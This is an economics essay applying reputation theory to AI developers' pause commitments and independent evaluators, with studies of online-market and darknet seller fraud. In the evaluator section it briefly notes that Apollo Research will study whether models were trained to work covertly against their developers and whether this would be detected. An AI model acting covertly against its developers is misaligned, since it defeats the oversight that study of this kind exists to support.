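Customers can eventually detect even a firm that cheats only occasionally from the record, but a motorist who has her car serviced twice a year would need about a thousand years to do so, unless she could also see what happened to other customers.

### Why a safe reputation wears away

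Noise also changes how an opportunist behaves once people trust him. An engine failure lowers a garage's reputation from 0.90 to 0.75, but only from 0.99 to 0.97, or from 0.999 to 0.997. Skimping raises the chance of a failure by only 20 percentage points, so skimping once at 0.999 lowers the garage's expected reputation by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. An opportunistic owner will accept that loss to save the price of the oil, but if he keeps skimping, the failures add up.

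Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, turned this observation into a theorem. One long-lived player meets a line of customers who each buy once. The player is either an opportunist or a committed type that always behaves in the same way, and its type never changes. The theorem needs three more assumptions:

- Any sign that customers might see can follow any action, so no single sign proves that the player cheated.
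- The signs differ enough between actions that someone who saw enough of them could work out which action the player was repeating.
- Customers have exactly one best reply to the committed type's behaviour, and an opportunist who could count on that reply would rather do something else.

Under these assumptions, if the player is an opportunist, the probability that customers assign to the committed type converges to zero in every equilibrium, for any fixed discount factor below 1.

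The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an opportunist could keep some reputation for ever. A customer who uses Bayes' rule can't expect to keep changing her mind about a fixed fact, so the probability she assigns to the player being committed must settle down. If it settles above zero, the signs must no longer be informative about his type. Because different actions make different signs likely, that can happen only if customers expect an opportunist to behave just as a committed player would. They will then trust him after good signs and bad ones alike. The opportunist can work out that he would keep their trust even if he cheated, so he cheats. But customers can follow the same reasoning, so they can't have expected him to behave like the committed type.

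The argument would fail if customers could see every action, because one lapse would expose the opportunist, and fear of exposure could keep him honest forever.

The third assumption matters most for the argument about AI developers. If keeping a promise benefits a firm even when nobody would react to a breach, an opportunist will keep it too, so its conduct never reveals its type. A developer could therefore keep a reputation for punctual safety reports permanently, whatever its type. The theorem applies to promises that the developer is tempted to break every time, where a long enough record does reveal its type, even if the record is noisy. Developers are tempted to break promises to pause, but pause decisions are too rare to produce a long record.

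### A reputation can fade and still have paid

This result seems to contradict an older one. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem about patient players to noisy monitoring. If the signals distinguish between actions, a patient enough player can expect to earn almost as much as if it could publicly commit to a strategy.

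An example from Cripps and colleagues shows how large the benefit can be. A trusted seller earns 2 for good work and 3 for bad work, and a distrusted seller earns nothing for good work and 1 for bad. Customers trust the seller if they think good work is at least as likely as bad. With the garage's failure rates of 10 and 30 percent, a seller known to be an opportunist can average at most 1.5 per period, however patient he is. If customers think there is even a small chance that the seller always does good work, he can expect nearly 2 per period in every equilibrium, provided he is patient enough.

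He can get this by imitating the committed type until customers are convinced. With perfect monitoring and a starting reputation of 0.01, at most six customers could be sceptical. Noise makes each good outcome less persuasive and, with these failure rates, raises the limit to an average of about 125. Because that limit is fixed, a sufficiently patient seller can accept the long wait.

The two results are compatible because they describe different parts of the seller's life. Fudenberg and Levine fix the customers' initial doubt and let the seller become arbitrarily patient. Cripps and colleagues fix the seller's patience and look at the distant future. Suppose a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 earns 2 per period for 200 periods, then loses his reputation and earns 1 per period forever. The first 200 periods carry 87 percent of the weight in his discounted average, which is 1.87, so at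 the start the eventual collapse hardly matters to him.

Customers who come after the collapse would see it differently. Cripps and colleagues give two reasons to care about the long run. A planner may care about people far in the future, and an outsider often doesn't know how old a relationship is. People who rely on a pause commitment are like late customers, because the models that would trigger the pause come after the developer has spent years building trust.

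### Doubt that never runs out

Cripps and colleagues concluded that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing the doubt about a player's type. George Mailath and Larry Samuelson had already built such a model, in which the firm may change hands without customers knowing. Wolitzky's lecture slides, *Reputation in Markets* (2024), present a simple version. An *inept* firm can't do careful work, while a competent firm can but would save money by not doing it. In each period, the firm may get a new owner whom customers can't distinguish from the old one.

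If careful work is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which competent owners always do it. Suppose the firm changes hands in 5 percent of periods and half of the new owners are inept. However good its record, its reputation can't start a period above 0.975, and one bad outcome at that level lowers it to 0.93. The owner always has something to lose. (The model has a bleaker equilibrium too, in which nobody ever does careful work and customers expect nothing better.)

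Without turnover, that good equilibrium disappears. A long run of good outcomes would make the firm's reputation so secure that the firm could stop doing careful work. Customers foresee this, so a good name is worth little from the start. In the equilibria where firms don't randomise, they never do careful work. Turnover in every period is just as bad, because the previous period's record then describes someone else.

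The title *Your Reputation is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like to Be* sums up the motive in these models. The competent firm works to show that it isn't the inept type, whereas the opportunists in earlier sections imitated a committed type.

A firm can also sell its name. Mailath and Samuelson (2001), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, found that competent newcomers are most likely to buy an average reputation and try to improve it. Inept newcomers do better by buying a low reputation, or by buying a high one and running it down, so customers have most reason to worry about an excellent reputation just after it has been sold.

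When an AI developer's leaders can change, its past conduct is weaker evidence of how it will act, as premise 1 implies. But the possibility of change also gives its current leaders a reason to keep proving themselves, which they would lack if the developer's reputation were permanent and secure.

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, showed that hidden changes in who runs a firm can keep its reputation valuable, whatever has happened before. Even customers who have caught the firm cheating have to consider that someone better may now run it. The firm's payoff approaches what it could earn by committing itself to a strategy if it is patient enough, replacements are rare enough, and customers consider a wide enough range of types. These conditions hold in particular when the game is played very frequently. A garage that services cars every day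 comes close to that, but a developer may reach a pause threshold only once in several years, so the theorem gives little assurance about its conduct there.

A firm's incentive to invest in quality also depends on the kind of news customers receive. Wolitzky describes a model by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn in which customers learn a firm's quality from rare events. If the events are breakthroughs that prove high quality, a firm with a high reputation stops investing, because another breakthrough would add little. If they are breakdowns that prove low quality, the firm keeps investing, because one breakdown would ruin its reputation. The risk of an AI accident would give a trusted developer a similar incentive to keep its promises only if outsiders could trace the accident to a broken promise. An accident that could also have happened to a careful developer is closer to the failed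 engine.

### Records that the actor can edit

In the models discussed so far, the signals of a firm's behavior are noisy, but nobody can tamper with them. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) lets a firm delete bad entries from its record. The paper's main example is an online seller who pays an unhappy customer to take down a review.

An honest firm in this model always supplies high quality and never deletes entries from its record. An opportunist chooses its quality each period and can then erase that period's entry for a fee lower than the cost of supplying high quality. Consumers see the remaining entries, but they don't know how many are missing or how old the firm is.

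A trusted firm that supplies high quality earns 1 per period, and a firm known to be dishonest earns nothing. In every equilibrium, opportunists build reputations by supplying high quality for a while, and those with a long enough good record expect to earn more than 1. Yet an opportunist's expected payoff at the start is close to zero if firms live long enough. For instance, with an erasure fee of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, Pei's upper limit on this payoff is about 0.002 per period.

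Two conflicting pressures produce this result. An opportunist can always cheat, pay the fee and keep its current standing, so it will supply high quality only if one more good entry substantially improves its prospects. Its prospects can't improve in large steps for long, so it must reach a perfect reputation quickly. But consumers know that most honest firms have very long records, so a short record looks suspicious and reputation grows slowly. The conflict is resolved only if some opportunists give up, leave a bad entry in place and expose themselves, which leaves fewer opportunists among firms with clean records. A firm would expose itself only if its prospects were already about as poor as an exposed firm's.

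An honest firm does no better than an opportunist with the same costs and profits, since the opportunist could have copied it. A small fraction of opportunists can therefore destroy nearly all of the gains from building a reputation. Honest firms can recover some of these gains by committing to reveal only part of their history, but only if they are common enough that consumers would trust a firm they knew nothing about. Whatever disclosure rule honest firms choose, an opportunist earns no more than if consumers received no information.

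The length of a record is more informative here than it was for the borrowers who repaid eight loans, because only length distinguishes an honest firm from an opportunist that deletes its failures. Length can separate the two only because earning a good entry costs more than removing a bad one.

AI developers can't easily withdraw a report that other people have copied, and if they openly rewrite a promise, people can compare it with the old version. They have more control over what enters the public record. If a developer abandons an alarming test, or reruns it with different settings and publishes only the second result, outsiders may never learn that anything is missing.

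### Stopping, and stopping when it matters

An observer may see every action accurately and still not know whether it was the right one. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) illustrates this with deterrence. A state wants potential attackers to believe that it will fight back if and only if it detects an attack. The attackers can see when it has fought in the past but not what it had detected. If it fights half the time, they might conclude that it fights at random and that they gain nothing by behaving peacefully.

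In the model, an unwarranted fight costs the state 1 − *x* and a warranted one costs it *y*, where both *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1. If

y < 1 − x,

a state that means to fight a certain share of the time prefers to do so when it has detected an attack. Potential attackers can work this out, so the number of fights is enough to tell them what kind of fights they were. A patient state then earns at least as much as if it could commit itself to its best policy.

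When the inequality is reversed, the state prefers to fight when nobody has attacked, and its record is nearly useless. Suppose it reads the situation correctly 90 percent of the time, and a warranted fight lowers its payoff by 0.7 and an unwarranted one by 0.3. Commitment would earn it 0.9 per period. If potential attackers initially think commitment unlikely, it can expect only about 0.73, which it could have guaranteed without any reputation.

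For an AI developer, the equivalent of fighting is holding back a model. Outsiders can count the models a developer delays, but they can't easily tell whether each one was dangerous. The abilities that make a model dangerous often make it valuable too, so a warranted pause may well cost more in lost revenue than an unnecessary one. A developer that wanted to be known for caution could then delay a model it didn't much want to sell. Fear of lawsuits or a serious accident counters this incentive by making a dangerous model less attractive to release. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the danger. A developer whose model could help thieves attack its own customers has more reason to stop than one whose model would mainly harm strangers.

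An honest actor can also have a reason to behave badly when others can't see the circumstances. Wolitzky's slides include a model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki about a mechanic who sees whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. Motorists see which repairs earlier customers got, but not which repairs their cars needed. If an honest mechanic has happened to get many cars that needed new engines, one more replacement might convince everyone that he is dishonest. He therefore has a reason to give the next such car a tune-up instead. Motorists foresee this and stay away at that point. The previous replacement then becomes the one that would drive customers away, and the same reasoning applies to it. For a very patient honest mechanic, the value of the business falls almost to zero.

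Critics sometimes accuse AI companies of exaggerating dangers to advertise their models. A developer that took the accusation seriously might hesitate to report that a model had really crossed a threshold, especially if it had already reported several crossings.

### Thresholds that developers judge for themselves

A pause commitment applies only after someone, usually the developer, decides that a model has crossed the threshold. The threshold's wording leaves room for judgement, as "significantly" does in Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A developer that wanted to go ahead could therefore report, without lying outright, that its model had not crossed the threshold.

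Outsiders then see a series of findings that the threshold was not crossed, and what they should conclude depends on how often they think models really cross it. Suppose an honest developer detects and reports 90 percent of crossings, and an opportunist reports none. If one model in five crosses a threshold, the honest developer reports "not crossed" 82 percent of the time and the opportunist always does, so each such finding slightly lowers a developer's reputation. Ten in a row lower it from 0.90 to 0.55. If one model in fifty crosses a threshold, the same ten findings lower it only to 0.88.

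So a record without crossings is mild evidence *against* a developer, and it is strong evidence only if outsiders have independent reasons to think that some of those models were dangerous. The developer's own tests can't supply those reasons. A reported crossing would rule out this particular opportunist, though a more careful one might report crossings when doing so would do it little harm.

Weak tests also give a developer an honest excuse. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, said that results may reveal little about a model outside the settings where it was tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Better tests would therefore help outsiders judge developers as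 well as models.

An inspector inside the company could help even before the tests improve. If the inspector objected to 80 percent of deliberately weak evaluations and 5 percent of sound ones, one objection would lower a developer's reputation from 0.90 to 0.36. The failed engine, by comparison, lowered the garage's only to 0.75. The benefit depends on outsiders hearing about the objection.

### What outsiders can check in late 2026

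In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed inspectors of this kind, who would work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same kind of access. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI signed a White House document in which they agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The agreement is voluntary, and NPR took the document as a sign that no federal regulation was coming for now.

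The companies had promised editorial freedom before they negotiated it. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports, but said that it normally redacts confidential information. Both have a legitimate worry about trade secrets, but the details a rival would like to steal can be the same ones a reader needs to judge a risk.

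Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. In October it gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can disclose any removals and say whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

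These terms make it much harder to edit the record in Pei's sense, because METR can at least point to a gap. METR could still miss things, though. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access, but argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

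Anthropic chose a less independent firm as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay it directly for the work. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since their December 2025 partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with such ties may have to risk its own reputation for honesty to be hired again.

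On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened inside the company, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. These questions are important, but they are separate from whether a model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

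Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

An inspector may learn most about a doubtful threshold decision by talking to staff, who know which tests the company considered and dropped. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues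 were now afraid to speak to third parties. If he is right, evaluators could have good access to documents and still miss decisions that nobody wrote down.

The law does not yet settle who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that admitted to crossing its own pause threshold and carried on could face legal trouble. It would be much harder to pursue one that had concluded from weak tests that its model fell below the threshold. An outside evaluator who had seen the tests could supply the missing evidence. But none of the reported agreements lets the evaluator make the decision, and a warning that reaches the public only after a model's release cannot prevent that release.

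## Online sellers and marketplaces that defraud customers after earning good ratings

Economists can check these models against records from online markets. Customers rate a seller after each sale, later customers see the ratings, and researchers can see roughly when the seller stops trading.

Fraud by people with good ratings takes three forms. A seller may deliver cheap goods but take payment for expensive ones without sending them. A seller may provide worse service before leaving the market. The operator of a marketplace, who holds payments on behalf of buyers and sellers, may close the site and take the money. When a seller or an operator disappears with money owed to others, traders call it an *exit scam*.

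### Cheating only on expensive goods

Many rating systems give a $10 sale the same weight as a $1,000 sale. Suppose a seller delivers 99 items at $10 each, then takes $1,000 for an item it never sends. It has delivered 99 percent of its orders, and its rating will look excellent. But customers have paid $1,990 and received goods worth $990, just under half of what they paid.

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) use the term *value imbalance* for the weakness that lets sellers earn good ratings on small sales and then cheat on large ones. They simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers for 1,000 days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random on half their sales, and a third used whichever cheating strategy they were testing. An honest seller kept 25 percent of the price as profit and a cheat kept all of it, so one dishonest sale earned as much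 as four honest ones at the same price.

In the value-imbalance test, the cheats tried to deliver small orders and take payment for large ones without delivering them, while keeping their ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum. The table shows a cheat's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, under five rating systems that computer scientists had proposed.

| Rating system | Cheats at random | Cheats on large sales |
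|---|---|---|
| Buyers use only their own experience | 122 | 146 |
| Buyers pool their reports and weight every sale equally | 63 | 126 |
| Buyers use their own experience, or others' reports if they have too little | 58 | 225 |
| Buyers use their own experience, or ask their neighbours | 82 | 200 |
| Sellers need enough "trust units" to cover the value of each sale | 0 | 35 |

Honest sellers earned more than sellers who cheated at random under four of the five systems, but sellers who cheated on large sales earned more than honest ones under four of the five. Kerr and Cohen think the cheats earned as much as 225 percent partly because buyers with enough experience of a seller stopped using other buyers' warnings.

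The simulation used an untuned strategy for the cheats, so a careful cheat might do even better. But two-thirds of the simulated sellers were dishonest, which is a harsh test. A simulation can show that a trick would be profitable, but not how many real sellers use it. The field studies below mainly measure ratings, prices and departures, and provide little evidence on whether the same seller treats cheap and expensive orders differently. So the form of fraud closest to premise 4 has the least evidence from real markets.

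The trust units in the last row of the table are Kerr and Cohen's own proposal. When a sale begins, the market operator locks up some of the seller's units in proportion to the sale's value. The seller gets them back, plus a few more, if the sale is honest and loses them otherwise. A seller therefore can't use a handful of $10 sales to qualify for a $1,000 one.

A seller that is about to leave has no further use for its units, so it can cheat until they run out. New sellers received some units free because they could not have made a first sale without them. Cheats who combined several tricks and kept opening new accounts earned 578 percent of an honest seller's profit. Weighting by value works much better when a seller can't come back under another name.

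A seller with a long record can cheat once with little effect on its rating, because one bad sale barely changes an average over 10,000. Fan, Tan and Whinston found that popular feedback systems did not give sellers a lasting incentive to stay honest, and proposed *exponential smoothing*, which gives recent sales more weight. If the latest sale counts for 10 percent of the score, a seller with a perfect score of 1 drops to 0.9 after cheating once, whether it has made 100 sales or 10,000. They also designed a version for goods that vary in value. A seller can still earn a high smoothed score entirely on small orders unless the system also weights sales by value.

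### Sellers whose service gets worse

The best-known evidence from a legal market comes from eBay. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) assembled the histories of a panel of sellers. On average, a seller's sales grew by 5 percent a week before its first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week afterwards. Later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and did much less damage.

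Cabral and Hortacsu concluded that sellers took less care over their orders after a first negative rating because they had a less valuable reputation to protect. To check whether buyers had instead become harsher once somebody else had complained, they asked a student to compare first and second negative comments without knowing which came first. The student judged the second comment nastier in 51 percent of cases, about what chance would produce.

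This fits the rule that an opportunist keeps a promise only when the temptation is no larger than *V*. But the eBay sellers behaved worse after their reputation had suffered and *V* had fallen, whereas premise 4 of the argument about AI developers concerns an actor whose reputation is intact when a large temptation arrives.

Sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and sellers received negative ratings at a higher rate just before leaving than over their whole history. Some were probably using their reputations to cheat buyers before they left. Others may have fallen behind with their orders and then given up.

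Even when the decline was deliberate, the ratings may have come too late to warn anyone. A buyer whose parcel never arrives might wait two weeks before complaining, and the seller can keep taking orders until then. In one of Kerr and Cohen's tests, cheats delivered goods for 45 days, took payment without delivering for the next 15, and then opened new accounts. They earned more than honest sellers under three of the five reputation systems tested.

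In an earlier version of their paper, Cabral and Hortacsu point out that an eBay seller can "buy" a reputation without selling anything, by collecting favourable feedback as a customer. That feedback shows that the seller pays its bills, but it is poor evidence that the seller will deliver an expensive camera.

### Drug sellers whom nobody can sue

Darknet markets are websites reachable only through software that hides users' identities and locations. Many sell mainly illegal drugs, which arrive by post, and buyers pay in a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin. A cheated buyer can't go to court, so these markets show how well reputation works without legal enforcement.

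*Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (Janetos and Tilly, 2017) uses 572,266 reviews of 1,482 sellers on the Agora market, collected between January 2014 and August 2015. The average rating was 4.93 out of 5. Most reviews gave the maximum of 5, and the next most common rating was zero.

A high rating was worth little to a seller with few reviews, presumably because buyers knew it might be luck. Among established sellers, those with high ratings charged about 20 percent more than those with low ones. Janetos and Tilly estimate that a good new seller whose rating slipped from 5.00 to 4.99 could expect to lose about 2 percent of its future profits, and a bad seller 11 percent. They conclude that the market would have collapsed without ratings.

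Poorly rated sellers tended to leave, which raised the average rating among the remaining sellers even if nobody's service had improved. This *survivorship bias* makes a long record look like a cause of good conduct, when the link between the two may partly result from bad sellers dropping out.

The Agora results don't show whether well-rated sellers later turned dishonest. In Janetos and Tilly's model, each seller's quality is fixed and its only decision is when to leave. Janetos and Tilly also had to infer departures from the date of a seller's last review, and a seller who stopped receiving reviews could have retired, been arrested, moved to another site or stolen customers' money.

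*Scamming and the Reputation of Drug Dealers on Darknet Markets* (Espinosa, 2019) used offers on a market called Hansa in March 2017 to estimate that, for three types of drug, a randomly chosen seller would send the goods with an average probability of more than 83 percent. Espinosa acknowledges that the estimate may overstate or understate how much ratings help, because sellers differ in ways the data don't capture and a market that works well may attract more scammers.

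An 83 percent chance of delivery seems inconsistent with Agora's average rating of 4.93, which would mean that only 1.4 percent of sales had gone badly if every rating were either 5 or 0. The two figures come from different markets, and cheated buyers may not leave ratings. A randomly chosen seller is also very different from the seller in a typical sale, because customers tend to buy from sellers with long, good records. A dishonest seller can therefore have a listing on the site but make few sales.

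Cuevas and Christin (2024), in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, come closest to asking whether a good rating can predict a seller's disappearance. They studied eight markets that operated at various times between 2011 and 2023. Feedback scores helped explain how long sellers lasted but did not predict which ones would disappear in the short term. A model that also used other information was better at identifying sellers who would leave within one to three months.

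Many sellers seem to have left while their ratings still looked acceptable. If most had left after a visible collapse in their ratings, the ratings alone should have predicted departures better. Those who left with acceptable ratings did not necessarily defraud anyone, since honest sellers who retire do the same. Batikas and Kretschmer (2018) add that negative feedback made sellers more likely to leave, but had less effect on those with a long trading history.

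Some well-known sellers have stolen from their customers. Synack's *Criminals robbing criminals* describes a marijuana seller on the Evolution market who announced his exit scam and apologised effusively to his customers. A few weeks later, Evolution's operators robbed the market's other users.

### When the marketplace takes the money

On a darknet market, the buyer usually pays the operator, who holds the money in *escrow* until the parcel arrives and then passes it to the seller. Escrow removes most of a seller's temptation to take the money and send nothing, but it also gives the operator control of thousands of payments.

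In early 2015, the marketplaces Evolution and Agora together handled more than 90 percent of the darknet drug trade. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, describe Evolution as the largest market, known for stability and professionalism. In mid-March its operators froze the escrow accounts and stopped users from withdrawing bitcoins, blaming technical difficulties. Traders began to suspect a scam after two or three days, and within a week the site was gone.

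Eschenbaum and Liebert report an estimated loss of 130,000 bitcoins, then worth about $34 million. That sum includes money traders had left in their site accounts, which the operators also controlled, so the amount in escrow must have been smaller.

Agora closed five months later. According to Janetos and Tilly, its operators cited security concerns, announced the closure beforehand and returned the money. The two sites had offered the same services and charged sellers the same fees. Their operators had pooled, or behaved alike, for more than a year until they closed. A trader who compared their records in February 2015 would have found little to show which operator would steal and which would pay everyone back.

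The $34 million explains less than it seems to. Suppose an operator charges a 4 percent fee and always holds two weeks' worth of sales. Stealing the balance would gain him the equivalent of 50 weeks' fees. If sales stay level and he values each week's income at 99 percent of the previous week's, his future fees are worth 99 weeks' fees today, so he stays. At 98 percent, they are worth only 49 weeks' fees, so he steals.

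The size of the market doesn't affect this comparison, because doubling the sales doubles both the balance and the fees. But a small change in the operator's prospects can reverse his decision. Lowering the weight from 0.99 to 0.98 has roughly the same effect as adding a 1 percent chance each week that the police will shut the site. If he expects sales to grow quickly, he has a reason to wait, like the bookkeeper whose account was about to grow.

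*Dark Ending* (Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro, 2023) offers some support for this. Established markets were more likely to disappear when their trade began to change, including when it declined. But markets also often closed while under attack or while growing fast towards a peak. An operator who expected that growth to last should have waited. The study had detailed data on only six markets, and just two of those ended in exit scams.

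They also counted how 21 large English-language markets had closed between 2019 and May 2022.

| How the market closed | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exit scam | 10 | Empire Market, whose operators took about $30 million in 2020 |
| Voluntary closure | 6 | White House Market, which let sellers complete their open orders in 2021 |
| Police action | 5 | Hydra Market, which police shut down in 2022 |

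Operators chose how to end the 16 markets that police did not close, and they stole the money in 10 of them. This rate is high, but it covers a market's whole life. If such a market lasts a year and the risk is spread evenly, the chance of an exit scam in any one week is about 1 percent. A trader could therefore sensibly use a market for small orders while thinking its operator would quite likely steal from somebody eventually.

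Some closures are hard to classify. When a site disappears and no police force claims responsibility, observers tend to assume a scam. Wang and colleagues attributed Monopoly Market's closure to the police, although no agency had confirmed it. Synack quotes one user who also doubted that it was a scam, partly because the administrator had been "scrupulously fair". The user may be right, but people could have said much the same of Evolution's operators. Aurora Market's administrators even warned an interviewer that greedy operators would run off with millions in about five months. According to Wang and colleagues, Aurora closed in an exit scam about three months later.

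### What a lost reputation cost

The sellers on Evolution lost their ratings along with their money. Those who moved to Agora had to open new accounts, but many kept the same public encryption key, a code that buyers use to send them private messages. Eschenbaum and Liebert used these keys to match sellers' accounts on the two sites. Because the sellers had not chosen to lose their ratings, the researchers could measure the value of a rating separately from the quality of the seller.

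The sellers' prices fell gradually, by up to 9 percent on average. The discount was largest after seven to nine weeks and disappeared after twelve or thirteen, about how long a new seller needs to earn a high rating. Janetos and Tilly similarly found that new sellers on Agora charged about 10 percent less than those with more than 5,000 reviews.

Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate that sellers lose an average of $4,800 in revenue, and that buyers pay a seller they recognise as good $1,650 a week more than one they can't yet judge. A seller who lost that whole amount each week, and needed twelve weeks to replace a ruined reputation, would lose about $20,000. On these figures, a seller holding payments for more than $20,000 of unsent orders could profit by keeping the money and reopening under a new name, as long as nobody recognised him.

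A good rating can also become more valuable when buyers grow more suspicious. Chua (2021), in *Measuring the Deterioration of Trust on the Dark Web*, studied a 2017 police operation that began with an ordinary takedown and continued with officers impersonating people in the trade. The takedown did not noticeably reduce trust on Dream, a rival market, but the impersonation did, and Dream's top-rated sellers then earned a larger premium over other sellers.

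Buyers seem to know that a high rating doesn't rule out an exit scam. In a student paper on cocaine listings on Dream, Chun (2019) found that prices differed depending on whether the seller offered escrow, even though nearly all the sellers had high ratings. Chun interprets the difference as a discount that sellers without escrow must give because they might disappear with the payment.

*Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour* (2025), another study of darknet markets, found less fraud where sellers used signals that take money or effort to produce. Signals that take little of either, such as verbal assurances, could win buyers' trust at first but were associated with more fraud.

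### From anonymous traders to named firms

Nobody has a reliable count of how many sellers and operators steal money and leave after a good record, and how many do so after a decline. On both eBay and Agora, sellers leave more often after poor ratings, but most of those departures may be business failures. The famous thefts by market operators happened while their markets were still trusted. This is partly a selection effect, because an operator who steals in the first month never runs a large market and is unlikely to appear in a list of major ones. The count by Wang and colleagues also leaves out operators who were still trading honestly at the time.

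These cases show that a good record can precede a large theft, and the contrast between Evolution and Agora shows that such a record may reveal little about how a marketplace will close. The cases don't establish what proportion of well-regarded actors will defect.

Anonymity also makes darknet markets a poor guide to how often named firms would cheat. An operator who robs one market's users can open another market under a new name the next month. An AI developer can't shed a bad reputation that way, and it has offices, shareholders, and executives whom a court can summon. These constraints deter open fraud more than they deter a developer from going ahead with a model after a disputed test result, since in that case outsiders would first have to agree that the developer had broken a promise.

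The remedies are easier to apply to developers. An observer could weight each promise a developer keeps by what was at stake, so that many low-stakes promises would count for little. Named firms can't get around such a rating by returning as newcomers. A developer could also back a commitment to pause with a refundable deposit held in escrow, which it would lose by going ahead. Evolution's escrow protected customers from dishonest sellers but not from the marketplace's operators, who held the money.

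## Borrowers with good records and growing credit

The operators of Evolution stole while their record was still good, and the borrowers in Camerer and Weigelt's laboratory defaulted more often as their last loan approached. In ordinary lending, however, a long record can discourage default. A firm that has repaid for years can borrow more cheaply than a newcomer and would lose that advantage by defaulting. Diamond (1989), in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, worked out when this is enough to make a reckless borrower careful.

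### A record worth protecting

In Diamond's model, borrowers take out one loan of the same size each period, always from a new lender. The lender can see whether a borrower has ever defaulted, but not what he does with the money. Safe borrowers have only a project that always pays off, while risky borrowers have only a gamble that returns less on average than lenders need. A third group, the opportunists, can choose between the two projects each period. They are tempted to gamble because the lender bears most of the loss if the gamble fails.

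Suppose each loan is $100 and lenders need $110 back on average. The safe project pays $120. The gamble pays $135 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of $108. Of every 100 new borrowers, 60 are safe and 40 are risky, and there are too few choosers to affect the interest rate.

On the first loan, all 60 safe borrowers repay and so do 32 of the risky ones. Lenders must therefore charge 110/0.92, or $119.57. The eight who default have shown that they aren't safe borrowers, so nobody lends to them again. Of the 92 who remain, about 86 will repay the second loan, and the amount owed falls to $118.22. Diamond's formula for loan *t* generalises this count:

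rₜ = r × (fπᵗ⁻¹ + 1 − f) / (fπᵗ + 1 − f).

Here *r* is what lenders need back per dollar, *f* is the initial share of risky borrowers, and π is the chance that a gamble pays off. The top of the fraction is the share of the original borrowers who still have a clean record, and the bottom is the share who will also repay this loan. As the risky borrowers drop out, the fraction approaches one and the amount owed approaches $110.

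A chooser who owes *D* gets 120 − *D* + *V* from the safe project, where *V* is the value of being able to go on borrowing. The gamble gives him 0.8 × (135 − *D* + *V*), because he loses his future credit as well as his profit if it fails. He therefore prefers the safe project when

V ≥ D − 60.

The table assumes a discount factor δ of 0.85 and a long future.

| Loan | Amount owed | V needed for the safe project | Actual V | Chooser's project |
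|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $119.6 | $59.6 | $40.1 | Gamble |
| 5 | $114.9 | $54.9 | $47.1 | Gamble |
| 9 | $112.3 | $52.3 | $51.7 | Gamble |
| 10 | $111.8 | $51.8 | $52.6 | Safe |
| 20 | $110.2 | $50.2 | $56.2 | Safe |

The chooser takes risky projects with his first nine loans. If he gets through them without defaulting, which happens only 13 percent of the time, he switches to safe projects because he now has cheap credit to lose. His character hasn't changed, and his record so far owes a lot to luck. When only eight loans remain, he has too little future borrowing to protect, so he goes back to risky projects.

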